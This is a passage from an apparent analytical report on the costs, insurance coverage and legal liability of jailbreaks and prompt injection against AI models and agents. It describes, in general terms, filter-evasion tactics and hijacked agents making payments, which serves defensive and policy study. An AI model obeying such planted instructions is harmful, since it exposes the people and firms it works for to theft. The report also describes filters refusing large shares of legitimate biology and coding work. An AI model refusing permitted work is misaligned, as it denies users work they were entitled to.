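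In the game, the attacker's gain also builds up day by day. That fits an attacker who steals computing power or keeps access to a shop's payment system, but not the Grok theft, in which a single transfer moved the tokens and a repair an hour later would have saved nothing. When an agent can make payments, the company has to prevent such a transfer or be able to reverse it.

Attackers in the game know exactly how good the defences are and care only about money. Real attackers often have to guess, which could lead them to attack a well-defended system or avoid a weak one. The pranksters and website owners behind most planted instructions have no daily profit to compare with their costs, so a deterrence threshold hardly applies to them.

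The assumption that every repair works is the most doubtful one for language attacks, because attackers can reword whatever a company blocks. If one repair in five also stops the rewordings, a rough correction is to count only those repairs, which cuts an m of 0.125 to 0.025. In the example, the chance of compromise would then be 89% instead of 75%, so after paying for more testing, the company would be worse off than it thought it was before.

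### A list of attacks that never ends

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing will ever finish. That depends on whether the set of all possible attacks on the system, called the attack surface, is finite or keeps growing.

Suppose there are N possible attacks. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being the one, or one of those, that testers discover. Repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most:

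N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

If there are 1,000 attacks and the defender has a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, the chance that any remain undiscovered after 1,000 rounds is at most about 4%. The defender is certain to find them all eventually.

The attack surface grows when a system starts to accept longer conversations, more kinds of files or new tools, because each makes new attacks possible. The defender can expect to block any particular attack eventually, but there may always be another that works, however long the testing goes on. A company could have fixed everything its testers found last year and still be open to attack today. Protection against these attacks is an ongoing cost, so a budget for a single round of testing before launch will be too small.

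A defender needs far fewer rounds of testing when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tries one of 1,000 attacks at random, including those already stopped. If each repair stops only one attack, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100, and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29.

Google tries to get this kind of benefit for the assistant in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company gathers new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, its bug bounty and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, and an AI system then generates variations on it. Google trains its filters on some of the variations and holds back others to test whether the filters catch attacks that weren't in the training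 data. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often, but gives no success rates or costs.

### What filters cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that withstood 3,000 hours of attack before a public test broke them, were expensive to run. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that filters against chemical weapons added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. A developer that spent $100 million a year on running a model would have paid another $23.7 million, about eighteen times the largest estimate of all the losses in the previous section, though the filters guard against weapons and not theft.

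A year later, Anthropic published a much cheaper design, Constitutional Classifiers++. The earlier system filtered the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers could get past both filters by spreading the harmful content across the two. A single filter that read the whole exchange did better but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then put a small, cheap filter in front of a better one. The small filter can be oversensitive because it only passes suspicious exchanges on and doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final design, the first filter is a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside the model as it writes. The model has already produced that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter.

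| System | Computing cost of filters (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the added cost of the final system at about 1%, which would reduce the developer's bill from $23.7 million to $1 million. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the system of a year before to 0.05%. On 100 million harmless queries, that would mean 50,000 refusals instead of 380,000. But the earlier design refused only 0.073% in the newer tests, so the new techniques can't explain most of the drop. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

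The evidence that the final system saves computing power is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 queries, but if the system were as weak as the version with two ordinary filters, they would still have found one or none about half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks of the two-filter version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

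Filters can make an attack less valuable even when they fail to stop it. Attackers had to break up or disguise their requests to get past the older filters, and this made the model's task harder. Anthropic applied two such methods to a difficult science test, and the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Defenders can't count on this effect, since the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 caused no apparent loss of ability.

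Other defences have a similar cost problem. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that many need several extra model calls to check a single query, which can multiply the cost of an answer and delay it. Retraining the model to refuse adds little to the cost of each query, but the developer has to pay for it in advance and again for every new model.

### How many honest users to refuse

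A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible when a filter has a narrow target and the developer can tolerate missing some attacks. Anthropic was more worried about missing an attack when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that a weaker model answered when they did.

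The burden fell much more heavily on biologists than on the average user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. But Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work.

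Independent testers measured what users lost to the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the weaker model handled about 8% of tasks in one broad index of useful work. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on a test of long tasks for agents. On a graduate-level science test, it scored 93.18% when the weaker model could answer the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Yet counting refusals as failures lowered its score on the same tester's overall index by only about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who writes business software would hardly notice the filters, while a biologist would mostly not get answers from the model they had paid for.

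Repairs can add to these costs. After Amazon researchers found the narrow jailbreak that led to the model's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding. Programmers have to deal with these mistakes every day, even after the developer has paid for the filter.

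### Strengthening the model or limiting the agent

A company can make an agent harder to hijack, or it can reduce what a hijacked agent is able to do. In the game, raising the attacker's cost tenfold and cutting the attacker's gain by 90% have the same effect on the deterrence threshold. But limiting the agent usually reduces the company's loss as well. The table uses the earlier example, in which effort costs the attacker $10 per unit. It assumes the company then buys whatever level of testing is cheapest overall, and it leaves out the cost of making the change.

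| Change | Discovery rate needed to deter | Cheapest discovery rate | Chance of compromise | Testing cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.125 | 75% | $8,250 |
| Attacker's cost rises to $100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | $1,500 |
| Attacker's gain and company's loss fall by 90% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% | $500 |

With limits in place, attackers succeed half the time, but a compromise does so little damage that the company is still better off and extra testing isn't worth buying. Limits also reduce losses if attackers are more numerous or more skilful than expected. In that case, a company that limited its agent loses $500 a day, while one that relied on deterrence loses $5,000.

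Ordinary code can enforce many of these limits, so rewording a message doesn't get around them. A cap on transfers made without approval would have stopped the $175,000 Grok payment however the Morse code message was worded. The cap would also need to apply to each day's total, or an attacker could send many small payments. Gavish lists similar measures at Google, including asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up links and restricting which tools an agent can use one after another. Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model.

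Requiring employees to approve an agent's actions takes up their time. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and checking each one takes an employee 20 seconds. At $50 an hour, checking every action would cost about $56 a day, or nearly $14,000 over 250 working days. If the company required approval only for ten risky actions a day, such as payments and messages to strangers, the cost would fall to about $700 a year. Requiring fewer approvals may also be safer, since someone who has to click 200 times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

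Removing a permission saves the time spent on approvals but loses the work the agent would have done. If automatic replies save an employee half an hour a day, an assistant that can read email but not send it costs the company $25 a day, about nine times the cost of approving ten messages. These figures are also invented, and a company that rarely needs automatic replies would lose less. It makes sense to remove the permissions nobody uses first, then require approval for the dangerous ones that people do use, and leave the rest alone.

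Limiting a model's tools can't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. Developers therefore have to make jailbreaks expensive or reduce what a jailbreak can obtain, for example by sending risky questions to a weaker model.

### What companies spend, and whose losses they count

Developers disclose some of their spending, mostly in units other than dollars. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but it didn't say how many there were. It is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times would cost about $1.3 million a year at $150 an hour. Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which is about $260,000 of labour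 at the same rate. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would have cost an outsider more than $1 million in computing time.

These sums suggest that the leading developers spend millions of dollars a year on preventing language attacks, and possibly much more. They don't show what the companies that deploy agents spend. Those companies decide what permissions an agent gets and whether anyone checks its payments.

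Companies may spend too little on defense even if they calculate correctly. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) explains that cyberattacks also harm people outside the firm attacked, so a firm that considers only its own losses can rationally invest less than would be best for society.

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm can spend far less on defense when its customers bear much of the loss. If the firm with a $100,000 expected loss that can halve its risk for $10,000 bears the whole loss, it spends about $27,900 and leaves an expected loss of $14,400, for a total of about $42,400. If customers bear 80% of the loss, the firm's own expected loss is only $20,000, and it spends about $4,700. The remaining expected loss is $72,100, most of which falls on customers, and the total cost to everyone is about $76,800. If customers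 bear 90% of the loss, the firm spends nothing.

The same reasoning applies when the attacker responds. The most a company should pay for deterrence is proportional to its own loss, L, while the attacker's gain depends on what the customers' accounts are worth. In the Instagram case, users lost control of their accounts and Meta had to repair a tool. A company has little financial reason to pay for the level of protection its customers would choose unless they leave or the law makes it compensate them.

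A developer can also lose far more than its customers do. Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off on June 12 and didn't restore it until July 1. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that the jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify. The jailbreak itself therefore probably did customers almost no harm, but the company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model. A developer that fears another suspension has good reason to spend more on its filters than any record of thefts would justify, and to accept that the filters will block some harmless questions.

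## Does insurance cover a language attack?

A company can insure against losses from attacks it can't prevent, but its policy may not cover a language attack. Cyber policies usually pay when somebody breaks into a computer system, and an attacker who hijacks an agent may not have to break into anything, because the agent logs in with its own password and does something it has permission to do. American courts have disagreed for years over a similar gap in crime policies, in cases where the criminal deceived a person. Insurers are now revising their policies, some to include AI and others to exclude it.

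### An attacker who never logs in

Cyber policies cover costs such as ransom payments, lost business, system repairs and legal fees. Most are still written for losses caused by a specific security event, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August. Typical examples are an attack that takes down a server and an employee who steals data.

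The Cline case fits that description, because somebody used a stolen key to publish a false version of the software. The Grok theft fits less well, because nobody stole a password. Bankrbot paid because the order came from an authorized account.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats to AI systems with 26 insurance products and exclusions. One of its examples of an unsettled question is whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The paper calls this kind of exposure silent because the policy neither promises nor excludes cover.

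A policyholder could argue that the attacker had no right to read the company's files and used the agent to gain access to them. The insurer could reply that the agent was allowed to read the files, that anyone may send the company an email, and that every login was valid. The policyholder's argument is stronger when the agent sends files to the attacker than when it only makes a bad payment, because a payment doesn't show the attacker anything inside the system.

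A language attack at least involves an attacker. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are losses with no conventional attacker and perhaps no misuse of credentials. The PocketOS deletion was one such loss.

The company may have trouble proving that an attack, rather than the agent's own mistake, caused the loss. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that agents leave little record of what they did and why, and don't always behave the same way twice. If an agent read 5,000 messages before making a payment, the insurer can treat the payment as the agent's mistake unless someone finds the message that misled it.

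### When the victim was a person

Crime insurance covers stolen money, but many policies distinguish computer fraud from social engineering, and the limits can differ widely. The chief executive of SJ Computers, an American company, phoned a supplier to check a change of bank account and left a voicemail. He got no reply before the deadline, and the company paid the invoices, which were false. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss*.

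The company first claimed under its social engineering cover, and the insurer, Travelers, accepted. The company then noticed that its computer fraud cover had a higher limit and asked for the loss to count as computer fraud. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2022) refused, because the policy made the two covers mutually exclusive and the loss fell "squarely" within the social engineering cover.

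Other policies had no separate cover for social engineering or were worded more ambiguously, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about what counts as computer fraud.

| Case | What the fraudsters did | Did the computer fraud cover apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (2016) | Posed as a supplier by phone and email, and had payments sent to a new account | No |
| InComm (2018) | Redeemed the same prepaid credit more than once through an automated phone line | No |
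| Medidata (2018) | Made emails appear to come from a senior colleague | Yes |
| American Tooling (2018) | Posed as a supplier by email and gave new bank details | Yes |

Apache's policy covered losses resulting directly from the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. The company checked the request badly, then made what the Fifth Circuit (2016) called "authorized payments of legitimate invoices" to the criminals' account. Simpson Thacher's *Fifth Circuit Rules That Computer Fraud Provision Does Not Encompass Fraudulently-Induced Wire* (2016) explains that the court decided the email was only one part of the chain of events behind the loss.

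Medidata won about $5.8 million in damages and interest from its insurer after fraudulent emails led its employees to transfer money. Its policy covered the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled that the code the fraudsters used to disguise the sender of their emails had entered the email system and changed how it displayed the sender. The court also ruled that the employees' role did not break the link between the fraud and the loss, because they made the transfer the same day, believing that a superior had asked for it.

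American Tooling's loss looks much more like Apache's. A criminal intercepted the manufacturer's emails with a Chinese supplier, impersonated the supplier and asked for payment to different accounts. The company had no procedure for checking the new details. A lower court sided with the insurer, but the Sixth Circuit reversed, finding that computer fraud had directly caused the loss, according to Justia's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co* (2018).

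In these rulings, two companies that paid a false supplier in much the same way got opposite results, so a company whose AI agent pays a false supplier can't be sure what its crime policy covers. The rulings don't flatly contradict each other, because the policies had different wording and the courts applied different states' laws. The Apache and Medidata decisions also don't bind later courts.

### Which cover fits a deceived machine?

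Some computer fraud wording describes prompt injection well. Simpson Thacher's *Email Impersonation Wire Transfer Loss Is Not Covered By Computer Fraud Provision* (2022) reports that the policy in the SJ Computers case covered fraud in which someone deliberately put data or instructions "directly into a Computer System" without authorisation. Someone who hides an order to an AI agent in an email is entering instructions into a computer system. If the agent then pays without asking anyone, there is no employee decision that could break the chain of causation, unlike in Apache's case.

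The social engineering wording fits attacks on AI agents badly. According to Healthcare Perspectives' *A Cautionary Tale* (2022), it required the "misleading of an employee or authorized person by a natural person" who impersonated a supplier, a client or someone within the company. An AI agent isn't an employee, and a court might not accept that it is an authorised person. Many prompt injections also don't involve impersonation.

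In the InComm case, fraudsters manipulated an automated phone system that customers used to load prepaid credit onto debit cards. They redeemed credit repeatedly, costing InComm $11.4 million. The Eleventh Circuit held that manipulating the phone system was a "use" of a computer. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Delivers Partial Victory for Policyholders* describes this holding as helpful to companies with similar public systems. InComm still lost because the fraud did not cause the loss directly enough. The lower court had blamed the loss on InComm's later decision to wire the money to a bank. It also warned against turning computer fraud cover into cover for fraud in general, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision of Insurance Policy*.

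Insurers can cite other precedents. Health providers used their authorised access to the insurer Universal American's system to submit false claims, and New York's highest court did not treat this as computer fraud. Holland & Knight's *Getting Fooled Into Wiring Almost $5 Million To A Thief* (2017) contrasts those authorised users with the Medidata thief, who had disguised the origin of the emails. In the Pestmaster case, the Ninth Circuit interpreted similar policy wording as requiring an unauthorised transfer, though the Sixth Circuit distinguished that case when it ruled for American Tooling, as Traub Lieberman explains. An insurer could argue that a company's agent was authorised to read the email and to pay.

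Coverage may therefore depend on the content of the attack. Hidden text that overrides the agent's instructions interferes with how the system works, which makes it more like the code in Medidata's email. A false invoice or invented market news only gives a working system false information, as the dishonest health providers did. Computer fraud cover fits the first kind of attack better than the second, even if both cost the company the same.

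Suppose a hijacked agent pays out $175,000, the value of the Grok transfer, and the company's insurance policy has the same limits as SJ Computers' policy. Ignoring any deductible, the company would recover $175,000 if the loss counted as computer fraud and $100,000 if it counted as social engineering. It would recover nothing if a court decided that the agent was not a person who could be misled and that its payment was authorised.

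Having an employee approve payments is one of the cheapest defences, but it could make an insurance claim harder to win. If the employee approves a payment that a hijacked agent proposed, the insurer can argue that the criminal misled a person. The computer fraud cover in the SJ Computers policy excluded entries that employees made because of fraudulent instructions. Approval is still worth having because preventing a theft is better than winning a claim for it. A company that requires approval should check that the limit on its social engineering cover is high enough.

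### Insurers include AI, exclude it or say nothing

Most cyber insurers have so far clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. Reuters reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording. QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the losses. That helps a company whose hijacked agent installs ransomware, but it is unclear whether an agent obeying a planted sentence would itself count as a conventional incident.

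Beazley followed in September with what it calls a clarifying endorsement, an addition to its cyber policy that expressly addresses AI-related events. The endorsement is meant to provide greater certainty within existing cover, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Salangsang warns that such additions often have their own, lower payout limits. A programme that pays up to $5 million for other cyber losses might pay only $500,000 for one involving AI.

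General liability insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI risks. In January, ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policies for much of the American market, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that arise from the technology. According to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into effect.

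These exclusions matter less for theft than one might expect from the number, because general liability policies mainly cover harm to other people and their property, and rarely cover stolen money. They would matter more if an attacker got a company's chatbot to defame someone, or if a hijacked agent damaged a customer's equipment. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues describe as absolute, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

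In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Brokers earn money by placing cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping policies broad. But Studer's argument fits language attacks well. Cline lost control of its publishing key because of a prompt injection, an agent with too many permissions and a stolen credential. An insurer with a broad exclusion could refuse such a claim because of the prompt injection, even though a stolen credential is an ordinary cyber loss.

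Many policies don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if customers distrust their old policies. But its concern has a precedent. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, insurers discovered cyber losses under policies that didn't mention cyber risks, and the Lloyd's market began requiring its members to state explicitly whether their policies covered such losses.

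Companies can also buy policies written for AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies that pass its audit, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Leung and colleagues judged from public materials that AIUC's policy expressly covers 44 of the 55 threats they considered and that Armilla's covers 30. Both counts are upper limits because the team accepted the insurers' product descriptions without reading signed contracts. The researchers expect most prompt injection claims to remain with cyber insurers, which have covered new methods of attack before, and AI policies to pay for things like a model's errors.

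The available insurance doesn't closely match the reported incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none involving model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Yet seven products cover model drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This gap suggests that insurers started with the risks they found easiest to define, although public incidents are a poor measure of private losses.

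There is little public evidence of how these policies work in practice. Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date", and Leung and colleagues found no published loss records for any of the AI policies. They left it to future court cases and claims to settle how the policies would treat prompt injection. Insurers settle many claims privately, so one may already have paid or refused a prompt injection claim without the public knowing.

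### A thousand claims from one flaw

Insurers set premiums based on past losses, and they have only a few years of loss data for AI agents. Cheaper attacks also make older records less useful. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, says that small businesses used to be safe because they weren't worth a criminal team's time. He calls AI-run ransomware "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses" (Snape, 2026, in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*).

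Even a long record could mislead an insurer if many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the average is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from that average, is:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

The insurer will usually get between 7 and 13 claims, and will get more than 20 in only about one year in 650.

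Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds an attack text that works against all of them. The average is still 10 claims a year, but in any given year the insurer gets either none or 1,000. In the middle row of the table, each customer has a 0.5% risk of its own, plus a 0.5% chance of a flaw that affects everyone at once.

| Source of risk | Average claims a year | Standard deviation | Chance of ten years without a mass claim |
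|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each customer | 10 | 3 | Practically certain |
| Half separate, half shared | 10 | 70 | 95% |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99 | 90% |

The insurer in the middle row would probably see about five claims a year for a decade. It could reasonably conclude that the risk was half its actual level, cut its premiums and then go bankrupt.

A shared flaw also makes insurance more expensive even when the insurer understands the risk. If each claim costs $100,000, the expected cost is $1,000 per policy in every row. The insurer could cover nearly any year's claims with $2 million if they were independent, but would need $100 million if the policies shared one flaw. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, it adds $100 to each premium in the first case and $5,000 in the second. Real insurers can use the same reserves to back unrelated risks, so the difference would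 be smaller, but few customers would pay several times their expected loss.

The example exaggerates how similar customers are. An attack that succeeds against one company's agent may fail against another's, and some agents can't do anything costly. If a flaw affected only a fifth of the customers but was five times as likely, the average would still be 10 claims, but the standard deviation would be about 44, which is 14 times as high as with independent claims. An insurer could also spread its policies over several developers' models, though a few companies supply most of the models and some attack texts work on more than one model.

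An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Salangsang. Some policies already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, and Verisk's Jenny Soubra told Reuters that insurers are discussing more exclusions of this kind. A customer might therefore be covered for an attack on its own agent, but not if the same text also hijacks many other customers' agents.

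Leung and colleagues consider this the only new problem that AI poses for insurance, and none of the products they examined covers it across an insurer's customers. They discuss possible solutions, including pools that share losses among insurers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed. AI has no agreed equivalent, because an outage at a provider may cost its customers little, while a flaw may cost them a lot without causing an outage. A government guarantee could cover the largest losses, but governments are unlikely to offer one until a disaster forces them to.

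*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies could have limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and builds better risk models. For now, even AI developers may be unable to buy enough cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

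### Can premiums buy better security?

Insurance can weaken security, because a company that expects compensation has less reason to prevent a loss. An insurer can counter this by charging careful customers less. Suppose a company has a 1% annual risk of a $100,000 claim and can halve that risk by having an employee approve ten risky actions a day. The approvals would cost about $700 a year, by the earlier estimate, but would reduce the insurer's expected cost by only $500. Even if the insurer passed on that whole saving, the discount would not cover the work. If the possible claim were $1 million, the discount could be $5,000 and the company would gain $4,300. Premiums are therefore more likely to change the behaviour of companies whose agents control a lot of money.

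Ordinary cyber insurance provides some evidence that insurers can change what companies do. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require a second login check before they would sell a policy. Leung and colleagues cite research by Talesh on how cyber insurers act as de facto regulators, turning disputed risks into standards that customers must meet. It is harder to tell whether insurers have reduced losses, because attackers changed their methods over the same years and companies had other reasons to improve security.

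Insurers can also end up rewarding paperwork rather than security. Salangsang advises companies renewing their policies to ask whether documents such as an AI usage policy, a list of tools and a risk assessment will affect the price. A company could have all three and still run an agent that emails customer records to an attacker who words the request cleverly.

AIUC tries to go further by combining a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Fortune (2025) reported on the company's launch and on AIUC-1, its safety standard for agents. The company's study cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers backed in the 1890s to test electrical products for fire risk. An auditor that also insures has reason to be strict, because it pays if a weak agent it certified causes an insured loss.

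That incentive works only if weak agents lead to claims fairly soon. In the example with one shared flaw, an insurer has a 90% chance of paying nothing for ten years, however careless its audits were, while earning money from every customer it accepts. Audits of agents also go out of date quickly. A lamp that passes a fire test will probably stay safe, but an agent may have a new model and three new tools within months, so an auditor would have to retest it often for the certificate to mean much.

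An insurer can check an agent's permissions more easily than it can estimate how often the model will follow a stranger's instructions. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages out. Any agent with all three is open to data theft by prompt injection, and removing one of them closes that route. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covers or excludes this combination, but they suggest that insurers consider it when deciding whom to insure and on what conditions. An insurer could ask about all three on an application form and charge more for an agent that has them.

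## Who pays when an AI system is talked into causing harm?

An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever was responsible for the loss, so liability law determines who pays in the end. Victims can sue the attacker, but they rarely find one with enough money to cover the loss. The loss then falls on the victim, the deployer (the organisation that put the AI system to use) or the developer of the model, and courts have barely started to decide which.

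### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent future accidents.

Judge Learned Hand had put a similar idea into a formula in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that a company owes a precaution if:

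B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice the comparison is between the precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a $20,000 safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from $50,000 to $10,000. That $40,000 reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so a company that does without it is negligent.

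When attacks become cheaper and therefore more common, a company can acquire a duty to guard against them that it didn't have before. This safeguard removes four-fifths of the risk. If the chance of a loss were 1%, it would save $8,000 on average, less than its $20,000 cost, and the company could reasonably skip it. At 2.5% the savings would equal the cost, and above that the company would be negligent if it still went without the safeguard, even though its own conduct hadn't changed.

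A company also can't easily call an attack unforeseeable once strangers can carry it out for a few dollars. That matters because courts have often excused a careless defendant when someone else's unexpected crime led to the harm.

The duty is harder to define because prompt injection has no complete fix. Leaving a website open to SQL injection is plainly careless, because a complete fix exists. With prompt injection, a company can only take the precautions that are worth their cost. In the example, $10,000 of expected loss remains after the first safeguard. If a second safeguard also cost $20,000 and halved the remaining risk, it would save only $5,000, so the company would have no duty to add it.

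Under a negligence rule, the victims bear that last $10,000 a year, while under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects whether a company does something risky at all. If an agent earns its deployer $8,000 a year and leaves customers with $10,000 of expected losses, a careful deployer would run it under a negligence rule and switch it off under strict liability. The choice of rule matters more for language attacks than for flaws that a company can repair completely, because more of the loss from language attacks remains even when everyone is careful.

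### Is persuading a chatbot a crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or goes beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a record in a police database to sell it. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it was irrelevant.

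It is hard to say which areas of a language model are closed to a user. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, find that someone who breaks into a private model and extracts information almost surely violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law is less clear about a jailbreaker with an ordinary account. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that an offender has to enter a forbidden area of the computer, and a jailbreaker only types into the box that every customer uses. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools the person inside into revealing a secret. Under another passage, obtaining information that was off limits is enough, so a jailbreak could be a crime.

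The law professor Ido Kilovaty is more confident that deliberately getting around a model's content restrictions is unauthorised access. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he argues that these restrictions are code that blocks the user. He also considers a difficulty raised by another scholar, Orin Kerr, who thinks bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". That test would be awkward to apply because some leading models are much cheaper to break than others. If courts used the cost to break as a guide, the law would protect the best-defended models but not the weakest.

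Indirect injection fits the act even less well. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* explains that the attacker writes on a page they control and the agent reads it with permission, so nobody bypasses an access restriction. A ruling from August 2026 may widen this gap. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. By the same reasoning, if planted text hijacks a shopper's agent, the person accessing the site is the shopper, who intended no crime. But the ruling is narrow, because it depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly.

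Prosecutors could also use a federal law that punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, which could cover a person who works through a deceived agent. Another part of the CFAA forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending a "program, information, code, or command", regardless of access. Albert and colleagues think a prompt could qualify, though Khanna treats that as an open question. Most courts don't count leaked information as damage, so under this part an injection that deletes files would be easier to prosecute than one that steals them.

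Fraud charges are also possible, but American law is unsettled on whether someone can defraud a machine. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform, by driving up the price of the assets he was borrowing against. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 a federal judge threw out the verdict, partly because prosecutors hadn't shown that he made a false statement to a platform that lent automatically.

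British law is a better fit. Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function in order to get access that the person knows is unauthorised. In one of two contrasting cases described in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, two police officers asked a computer operator for information they wanted for private reasons. They committed no offence under section 1, because the operator was allowed to answer such requests. Someone who misleads an AI agent could offer the same defence, since the agent was allowed to read the files it disclosed, but the defence is weaker because the agent is itself a computer that they caused to perform a function.

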